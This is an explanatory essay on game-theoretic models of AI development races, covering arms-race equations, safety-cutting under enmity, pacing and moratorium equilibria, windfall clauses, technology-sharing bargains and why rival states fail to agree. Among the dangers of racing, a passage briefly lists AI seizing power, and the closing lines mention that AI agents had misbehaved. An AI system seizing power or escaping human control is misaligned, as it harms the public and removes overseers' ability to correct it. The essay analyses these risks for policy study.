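Richardson said his arms-race model described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested its equations on the two alliances that fought the First World War, and took the exponential growth in their military spending between 1908 and 1914 as support. But arms lobbies inside each country could have produced the same growth, and so could a third power that both sides feared. Later researchers found only limited evidence that stable equations like Richardson's describe real arms races. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear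 powers. Researchers can also measure arms in many ways and try different time lags until the equations fit. Smith therefore values the model mostly for the questions it raises.

### When caution costs speed

Richardson's equations count weapons but leave out the danger of building them carelessly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) makes that danger central to a model of AI development.

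In their model, each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, so a team does not mind who wins when e is 0 and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

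Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the follower can expect (1 − e)s. To win instead, the follower has to make up the lead by choosing a safety level just below s − D, which is then its own chance of success. It gains by undercutting the leader if

s − D > (1 − e)s, which means s > D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, or full safety if D/e is above 1.

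Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could expect a payoff of 0.3 from losing but almost 0.4 from cutting its own safety enough to win. At 0.4, both options give the follower 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. If enmity is 1, the follower gets nothing from losing and undercuts any safety level above 0.2, so the leader chooses 0.2 and the risk is 80%.

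Both teams would prefer full safety. With enmity of 0.5, the leader would still win and get 1 instead of 0.4, while the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But if the leader chose full safety, the follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, so their problem is much like a prisoner's dilemma.

A worse potential disaster should help in this model, because it makes losing to a rival look better by comparison and so lowers enmity. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It finds that the size of the disaster has no effect on whether players wait or deploy, because all of them suffer equally and the harm cancels out when they compare the two choices. This can be right only if waiting does not make a disaster less likely. A developer may reasonably assume this if it expects its rival to deploy the same unsafe system next week, but not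 if its own delay would give both sides time to fix the system.

### Why more teams and more information can raise the risk

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, the average gap between the top two teams is a third of that maximum when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. In Tullock's contest model, by contrast, each firm spends less as more firms enter.

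The risk also depends on what the teams know. In this example, enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 4. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so capability matters more than recklessness. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give the following average risks.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 20% |
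| Its own capability | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has little reason to cut safety, because a small cut is unlikely to change who wins. Once teams know their own capabilities, weak ones start cutting safety to try to win, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is public, even two excellent teams cut safety if they see that their capabilities are close.

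Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters enough, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win. If enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only improves a state's chances. The paper calls a race decisive if a small advantage in score makes a big difference to those chances. In an example with high enmity, making capabilities public was riskier than keeping them private only in quite decisive races, where a score 0.2 higher gave a state at least a 77% chance of winning. In less decisive races, making them public was safer, because states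 that learned they were far apart competed less and states that were close had little to gain by being less careful.

The space race illustrates the danger of learning that a rival is close. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public, the United States hurried to launch its own satellite and succeeded within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it, and South Africa's neighbours could hardly have built a bomb even if they had known. AI developers get fairly predictable returns from computing power, although new training methods still bring surprises. That predictability suggests a decisive race, in which news that a rival is close could be dangerous.

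Telling rivals how much progress one has made is different from giving them the discovery. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers what would happen if every laboratory published its findings about AI capabilities immediately. No laboratory could get ahead, so all would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In reality, laboratories would publish late and keep some of their work private, and the work they did publish would help foreign rivals.

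### When developers copy whoever is winning

Developers may simply imitate competitors that seem to be doing well, rather than calculate so carefully. In *To regulate or not*, The Anh Han and three colleagues model a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. Developers tend to switch to whichever strategy has earned more.

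A developer that ignores safety works s times as fast as a safe one, where s now stands for speed, but it loses everything with probability p. Suppose that the final prize is close and matters far more than any income along the way. Let it be worth 1 per unit of time to a safe developer that wins alone. Two safe developers get 1/2 each. Two unsafe ones also share the prize but finish sooner, so each can expect (1 − p)s/2. Developers as a group are therefore better off being safe if

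p > 1 − 1/s

Safe behaviour needs a higher risk than this to spread. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe opponent, which wins the whole prize and can expect (1 − p)s. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of opponent, it can expect 1/4 if it is safe and 3(1 − p)s/4 if it is not. Safe behaviour therefore spreads if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 50% faster, s is 1.5 and the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

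| Chance that an unsafe developer loses everything | Better for developers as a group | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and his colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only in the middle range of risk. At lower risk, rules would hold back progress that benefits the developers, and at higher risk, developers choose safety anyway. But they count only the developers' gains and losses. If careless work also harms the public, regulation may be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk. With more than two developers in each race, the middle range grows and the range in which safety spreads by itself disappears, because each race is more likely to include an unsafe developer, which then wins.

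The results change if the prize is far away, because developers then depend on steady income, which they lose whenever customers discover that they have ignored safety. Safe behaviour spreads more easily, and developers can even be too cautious if the risk is low.

In this model every developer is equally likely to race against any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead gave some developers many more competitors than others, much as a large company competes in several markets. Unsafe behaviour became much less common. Placing developers on a grid with four neighbours each made almost no difference, which suggests that the drop came from the unequal number of competitors rather than from developers having fewer of them. Regulators might therefore influence a whole industry through the companies with the most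 competitors. This is more relevant to the thousands of firms that build products with AI than to the frontier, where there are only about three leaders.

Imitation also requires developers to see many races and survive their mistakes, so the model fits ordinary product safety better than a catastrophe that could happen only once.

### Followers who would rather gamble than lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead makes a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe for the Centre for the Governance of AI, challenges this. They model two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a version it understands well or deploy the most powerful version it can build.

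A state that is far behind has little chance of winning and usually waits. But if enmity is high and the follower is capable enough, it may gamble on a version of the technology it barely understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. If the follower caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely, so overall risk would fall. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster.

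This complicates the argument for increasing America's lead over China. The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants would make the race safer if American developers used the time to be careful and China saw no point in gambling, but it could make the race more dangerous if China stayed close enough for a gamble to work.

Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state will deploy a powerful weapon only if its risk of disaster is below 20%, and otherwise uses a weaker one with a risk of 5%. If researchers reduce the powerful weapon's risk from 25% to 15%, the state will deploy it, and the risk the state faces rises from 5% to 15%. The research makes the state safer only if it eventually brings the powerful weapon's risk below 5%. This problem is less likely between bitter enemies, since they may be willing to deploy the powerful weapon even at 25%, in which case any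 reduction in its risk helps.

### If there is more than one winner

Most of these models give the main prize to a single winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies how safety would change if companies promised to give away part of their profit if they won. If the winner gives half of its profit to causes that every company values as highly as winning, enmity falls by half. With a lead of 0.2 and an initial enmity of 1, the risk then falls from 80% to 60%. Giving away four-fifths of the profit would remove the risk. But the winner might be powerful enough to break its promise.

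Reducing enmity lowers the risk, or at least does not raise it, whether the best team always wins or luck plays a part. The same is true when states can wait to deploy.

The original model also leaves out a danger, because only the winner can cause a disaster in it. In practice, a state may have an accident while testing a technology that its rival finishes first. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that both sides take fewer precautions when either can cause a disaster, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. If neither side knows its capability, enmity is 1 and both contribute equally to the risk, their precautions can fall by half.

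### If safety does not always cost the same

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If better tools halved this reduction, a follower that dropped its precautions would gain only half as much ground, so the leader could be twice as careful. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk would fall from 60% to 20%. Making safety less of a handicap therefore weakens the race to the bottom, and can end it if the leader is far enough ahead. Some safety work may also speed up development, for example by making a product reliable enough to sell.

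Safety may depend on time as well as effort. In Gan's model, three laboratories race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Knowledge from safety research accumulates and makes every later system safer, and a year of research at the usual rate reduces the danger at each later stage by about 64%.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
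|---|---|
| Free race, with 5% of computing power for safety | 75% |
| Free race, with 25% of computing power for safety | 54% |
| One limit on capability research for all three | 4% |

The common limit would stretch this period from 18 months to 69, so most of the benefit comes from having more time. The figures of 75% and 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates. If safety research achieved little, a slower pace could increase the danger, because people would spend more months exposed to AI that nobody knew how to make safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows rivals to pause, and in its model faster safety progress also makes them more willing to hold back.

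### If rivals are divided

All these models treat a state or company as a single decision-maker. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas rejected this picture, arguing that countries build weapons mainly for domestic reasons. In Richardson's equations, a country that ignores its rival has a k of 0. If both countries in the first example did so, each would settle at an arms level of 1 instead of 2, so ending the rivalry would remove only half of their arms.

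Domestic pressure can also cause a runaway build-up on its own. If an arms industry wins larger orders as it grows, its influence may outweigh fatigue. Spending then keeps rising even if the rival has no weapons.

AI companies are divided too, between people who want to release a model now and people who want to test it longer. A close rival strengthens the case for release, as arms-race models predict. But investors who want growth and researchers who want to see their ideas work would still push for speed if the rival slowed down.

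## When would self-interested rivals slow down?

Companies and governments under this kind of pressure may still slow down if it is in their interest. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each rival always does better by racing. But rivals who face each other repeatedly can punish racing later, and the prospect of punishment can make slowing down the better choice.

### When rivals meet again

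Suppose two rivals play the prisoner's dilemma every year. Each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Let T be a player's yearly payoff from racing alone, R its payoff when both hold back, and P its payoff when both race. Let w be how much a payoff next year is worth to each player compared with the same payoff now. Impatience and doubt about whether the game will continue both lower w.

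A player that always holds back gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − w) in total. A player that races gets T this year and P in every later year, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w). Holding back is at least as good if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, w must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. Racing gains a rival 2 this year but loses it 2 in every later year. At a weight of 0.5, all the later years together count as much as this one, so the gain and the losses cancel out.

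Meeting this condition makes joint restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to race every year, racing is still the best response. Restraint also fails if both know when the game will end. Both will race in the last year because no punishment can follow. They then have nothing to lose by racing the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

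A race that one side can win for good is harder still. Let q be the chance that a year of racing alone brings a permanent lead, after which the winner gets 5 every year and the loser can no longer punish it. The condition becomes

w ≥ 0.5/(1 − q)

If q is 0.25, the weight on the future must be at least 0.67. Once q reaches 0.5, the threat of punishment cannot deter anyone who values the future even slightly less than the present. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly therefore have reason to doubt the threat will work. But they may also expect a disaster, which gives each side a separate reason to slow down.

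### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* combines both reasons in one model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause (speed 0) to full speed (speed 1). A safety threshold, the level of AI that people know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together at the same speed as the threshold.

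Suppose a year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Suppose also that safety advances at half that speed, and that the yearly risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each makes an extra half-year of progress every year. That adds 10% to its profits, while its rival's extra progress takes away 5%, so racing is worth 5% a year to each. When the risk of disaster is lower than that, both prefer to race. If a firm has a small lead over a rival that never slows down, it can drop to the speed of safety and avoid the danger until the rival catches up, but it gives up 10% a year in profit growth. The leader will therefore slow down only if the risk is above 10%.

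| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. If the rival had been willing to pace, the same slowdown would have led to permanent safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simpler game with the same pattern, in which each of two developers must be always safe or always unsafe. When an unsafe developer has between a 52% and a 92% chance of losing everything, it is stable for both to be safe and also stable for both to be unsafe.

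Each firm sees at once when the other speeds up, so a cheater gets no head start. The two firms can therefore keep pacing forever as long as both prefer joint pacing to a joint race. Grim triggers, in which a firm races forever once the other cheats, do not widen this range of conditions. If the firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them, cheating becomes more tempting and the range can shrink.

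The firms may also start slowing down too late. With a risk of 8% and future profits discounted at 12% a year, two equally advanced firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about three years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because by waiting they would give up too much growth and still be exposed to the danger in the meantime.

Faster safety progress favours pacing but does not necessarily end the race. If the risk grows with AI's distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI does at full speed. If safety advances at 90% of that speed, ten years of racing would put AI one year's progress above the threshold. At 99%, the gap would be little more than a month's progress. The smaller gap makes racing much less dangerous, but it also brings much less extra profit, and the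 two effects roughly cancel out.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If the risk of disaster were just under 5% a year, they would keep racing, even though the chance of a disaster within ten years would be nearly 40%. Most of the public would presumably want them to stop at a much lower risk. The model therefore gives some hope that firms can cooperate, but in it they would accept a lot of danger first.

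### Waiting for the other to stop first

In an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is a bigger step because a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. Beyond that point, even a firm left alone would rather stop than go on, so the first firm to stop can count on the other to follow.

If each firm is slow to learn whether the other has stopped, each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If detection is very slow, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

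It also matters whether each firm trusts the other to be rational, since a fanatical rival might never stop. When trust is low, the firms always race until disaster. At middling levels, they may stop at once or race until disaster, and when trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse, because with somewhat faster detection a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

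### When would a state prefer a moratorium?

Roussel and colleagues model two states that decide once, at the same time, whether to race to superintelligence or pause. They use these variables:

- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- The cost of losing control of superintelligence, C, falls on both states. If C is 3, this disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
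- The capability gap determines how likely the leader is to win.
- Technological uncertainty gives the weaker state a better chance.

A state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and no chance if it paused. The 15% figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

If two equally capable states both pause, with W at 1 and little uncertainty, each has a 50% chance of winning and expects 0.5. If only one pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises to 82%. The racer expects 0.69 from a safe win, minus 0.12C for the risk of disaster. A state whose rival pauses therefore does better by pausing too if C is above about 1.6.

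If the rival races, a state should pause only if C is above 8.9, a much higher threshold. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18% but reduces the risk of disaster only from 15% to 12%, because the rival will probably build superintelligence anyway. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the following results for different leads.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
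|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A leader is more willing to pause than a laggard because it will probably win without hurrying and because its caution removes more of the risk. A laggard has little chance of winning unless it races. This difference can help when the lead is moderate, because the threat of a less harmful disaster is enough to make the leader pause on its own, and the laggard will then pause too. When the lead is large, however, the laggard may see the leader's pause as its only chance to overtake.

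Both states are more willing to pause when losing is less terrible. When W falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2. Greater uncertainty here means that luck matters more in deciding who wins. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but somebody always wins in their formulas.

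In this model, a state can also "pause" and still win, so the pause is closer to very careful development than to a moratorium. A moratorium would delay the benefits of superintelligence, which makes it less attractive than the model implies, but it would also spare both states the fear of losing.

States act on the cost they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. However, most of this evidence shows what scientists and the public think, and American policy has since moved towards winning the race. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The thresholds do not depend on this claim, so readers can apply their own estimate of C.

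### The case against racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in a state's interest even if most of what its supporters believe is true. They identify four premises behind the case for racing:

1. It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the rest of the world.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets this advantage.
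4. A rival is racing to AGI or is likely to start.

They begin by granting all four, and argue that the race would still be too dangerous for the winner. AI could seize power, or somebody could misuse an obedient AI. A state that feared defeat could start a preventive war. Rapid change could cause one disruption after another until society broke down, or people could gradually lose control by handing too many decisions to AI. Technical research on making AI do what its developers intend directly addresses only the first of these dangers. The others also need laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to create.

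Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would delay safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if a developer would lose too much by stopping when a model fails them.

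They then question the second premise. A small lead may not allow one country to dominate another, and a large one is hard to keep when rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. AI that rapidly improved itself could produce a large lead, but it would also raise the chance that no country controlled the result.

In 2025 they disputed the fourth premise, arguing that no race to AGI was under way because governments were investing little in the most advanced models and researchers still moved between countries. This argument is weaker now that both the United States and China restrict exports of AI technology. But their other argument, that a state that races gives its rival a reason to do the same, holds whether or not a race has begun.

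Their conclusion that the race is a stag hunt depends heavily on the benefits of cooperation, which raise the value they give joint restraint from 3 to 5. Without those benefits, joint restraint would be worth the same as racing alone, 3, and a state that expects its rival to hold back would have no reason to prefer either. Some of the benefits depend on inspections and penalties that do not yet exist. They acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

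### If the more responsible side must win

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly discuss national self-interest, but many people who want America to race also argue on moral grounds that a democracy would be less likely than a dictatorship to use AGI for conquest or repression. In the best version of this argument, they accept that racing is dangerous but say the rival will race anyway, so the careful side could not remove the danger by slowing down and would only make a less careful government more likely to win.

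A made-up example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose the risk of disaster is 10% if a careful state wins the race and 30% if its rival wins. If they are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 20%. If the careful state holds back alone and its chance of winning falls to 10%, the overall risk rises to 28%. If joint restraint would lower the risk to 5%, holding back is safer only if there is at least about a 35% chance that the rival will follow. The required chance is higher if the rival's victory would be terrible even without a disaster.

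Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state can influence its rival through its own restraint, through negotiation and perhaps through threats. But in this example, the argument for racing holds even without certainty, as long as the chance that the rival will also slow down is below 35%.

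The argument is more vulnerable in assuming that the responsible side would stay responsible during a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race pushes even the leader to cut safety. If racing raised the careful state's own risk from 10% to 25%, the overall risk of a race would be 27.5%, almost the same as if the careful state held back alone. Even a 3% chance that the rival would follow would then justify holding back. Each side may also believe that it is the responsible one, and both would then have the same reason to race.

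### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could offer a rival something in return for staying out of the race, so that it needn't rely on the rival's goodwill. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that the leader offer technology. Its model is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

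In this game, two states do research that brings everyday benefits but sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race and brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser. Under the bargain, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the laggard does no research of its own. The gap stays the same, the laggard saves money and there are fewer accidents. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing for good, as in a grim trigger strategy.

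When the everyday benefits of AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept the bargain or give up. When the benefits are larger, a laggard will keep doing research however far behind it is, and a bargain may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both sides accept only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the gap is one discovery, the laggard refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking, and if the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because the laggard isn't much of a threat.

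Rivals can find it easier to reach a bargain when losing would do them more harm. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing in this example from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept a deal however far behind it was, but the leader no longer feared defeat enough to share anything.

Paying a laggard to stop its research can work less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead grows while the laggard does no research, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and may refuse the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Payments can still succeed in some cases where sharing fails.

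Such a bargain between the United States and China would reverse the current American policy of withholding technology. China would also have to accept the United States reaching transformative AI first. The United States may have too little to offer in return, because Chinese developers can already learn from American models through distillation and would gain less from a promise to share older technology.

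### Sharing the profits

Another approach is to make losing less harmful with a windfall clause, in which companies promise to give away profits. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. The clause can make a race safer only if companies are willing to sign it, so Bova and colleagues also studied when they would.

In the main example, two companies do not yet know which is more capable. Without a clause requiring the winner to donate its winnings, each expects a payoff of 0.58, where winning safely is worth 1. If the winner must donate everything, neither gains by beating the other, so both take full precautions. Each company's payoff is then the value it places on the donated money, so it should sign if it values a dollar given to the agreed causes at more than 58 cents of its own. With five companies, the race is more dangerous and the threshold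 falls to 33 cents, so companies have more reason to sign when the danger is greater.

A donation clause can also work after a leader has emerged. If winning safely and keeping all the profits is worth 1, a leader that would otherwise accept a 60% risk of disaster to stay ahead has an expected payoff of only 0.4. If it values a donated dollar 80% as much as a dollar it keeps, promising to give away about 65% of its profits would make full safety possible and raise its expected payoff to 0.87. Companies that signed before they knew who was ahead would therefore rarely want to withdraw, although the leader might try to negotiate a smaller donation.

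These results assume that the winner keeps its promise, but it might be powerful enough to ignore the courts. The clause is also less useful between states, because a government cannot give away half of a military advantage the way a company can give away half of its profits. To protect companies from signing alone, Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. A single company, perhaps one in another country, could then block it by refusing.

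## Why do rivals fail to reach agreements that would benefit both?

Rivals can fail to reach a bargain over technology or profits even when it would be worth more to both than a race. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines the same problem in war. Because war is costly, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it would produce. Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. They may have an incentive to hide how strong or determined they are, or they may be unable to make a promise that the other side can believe.

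He illustrates hidden strength with the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia refused to compromise because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan had better intelligence and knew its chances were better than Russia believed. But Russia would not have taken Japan's word for it, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have spoiled the plan. A laboratory with a powerful unreleased model has a similar difficulty, because proving what the model can do may help a rival match it.

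### When power is shifting

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a bargain now but one would later have a reason to break it. Suppose two states share something worth 10 a year and value each year at 90% of the one before, so the total is worth 100. If they fought a war, each side would lose 10 and the winner would take everything. One state is declining and has a 70% chance of winning now, but only a 30% chance from next year.

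If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60, which is 70 minus the cost of war. If it waits, it can get at most the whole 10 this year and then 2 a year, because from next year a war would be worth only 20 to it. Waiting is therefore worth at most 28 in total, so the declining state fights. Both states would do better with a permanent split of 6.5 a year for the declining state and 3.5 for the rising one. That split would be worth 65 and 35 to them, compared with the 60 and 20 they expect from war. But next year the rising state could demand 8 and get it, so the declining state doesn't believe its promise to take only 3.5.

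In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. Austria and Germany had this fear in 1914 as they watched Russia grow stronger. Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. AI that speeds up its own development could cause such a shift, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that this creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. A promise to share the winnings of an AI race, such as a windfall clause, has the same commitment problem.

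Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving away part of its new strength. For example, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. In Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing bargain, the leader similarly hands over technology as its own power grows.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals would not need to trust each other if each could immediately see when the other cheated. Inspections could make this possible, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom agree to them because an inspector who confirms that a military base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the other side can exploit what it learns, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

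Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 10 if it is caught. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be at least 50%. Spies and satellites already provide 20%, so inspections must add 30 percentage points. If every 10 points added exposes secrets worth 2 to the inspected state, it loses 6 in total. It will therefore reject an agreement that is worth 5 to it before that loss, but accept one worth 7.

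After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The obstruction kept other governments suspicious and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain similarly resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

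An inspector looking for a forbidden AI training run might also see the developer's methods and learn who its military customers are. If the inspector's government obtained the model's weights, it would have a copy of the model.

### Civilian and military uses that look alike

Inspectors need to see more when military equipment looks like civilian equipment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 technologies by how easily observers can tell military versions from civilian ones and by how widely armies and civilians rely on each technology.

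| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Satellites and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so nuclear inspectors have to go inside. States tolerate this because the inspections reveal little about the rest of their armed forces. Anti-satellite weapons have been harder to control. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit them three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. But the Americans feared that inspections would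 expose too much about the satellites their forces depended on.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same category as satellites and expect attempts to control military AI to fail because of this problem. They suggest that states regulate how they use such technologies instead of which ones they possess. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That would not help against a disaster that nobody survived. However, their argument mainly concerns agreements that forbid military uses and allow civilian ones. If an agreement instead limited how capable any AI may become, inspectors would not need to tell the two apart. Such a limit would sacrifice some civilian benefits, and states would still have secrets to protect.

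### Agreements that fail at home

Leaders also need domestic support for an agreement. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compares a negotiator to a player at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with legislators, agencies and interest groups at home. Each country has a "win-set", his term for the agreements its domestic groups would accept. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

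Suppose the US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, would accept only a treaty that kept Chinese AI at least six months behind, while the ministries and generals whose support China's leaders need would accept a gap of at most four months. Both countries' leaders might be content with five months, but neither could get that approved at home. This problem also arises outside democracies. In 1930, the Japanese military had a special role in deciding whether Japan would ratify a naval treaty.

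Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader makes a promise in good faith but then loses the vote at home. Other governments may find this hard to distinguish from cheating. Leaders also have a reason to exaggerate domestic opposition, because saying "my legislature would never accept that" helps in a negotiation.

Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition to arms control is a serious obstacle only because states refuse the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. Their argument is less convincing for AI, because investors and companies could lose money from a slowdown however good the inspections were.

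Domestic divisions can also help negotiators. At the 1978 Bonn summit, the American, German and Japanese leaders each promised an economic policy that a powerful minority in their own government already wanted. Foreign pressure helped each minority win the argument at home. Officials in Washington or Beijing who already worry about AI could likewise use an offer from the other government to win over their colleagues.

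### Evidence that comes too late

Early in a technology's life, people may not know enough about its dangers to agree on limits. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in a 1980 book. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

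A limit on the size of language models would have cost little in 2020, but few people could have said what harm it would prevent. By late 2026, governments had better evidence because AI agents had misbehaved, but developers had already committed to paying for years of computing.

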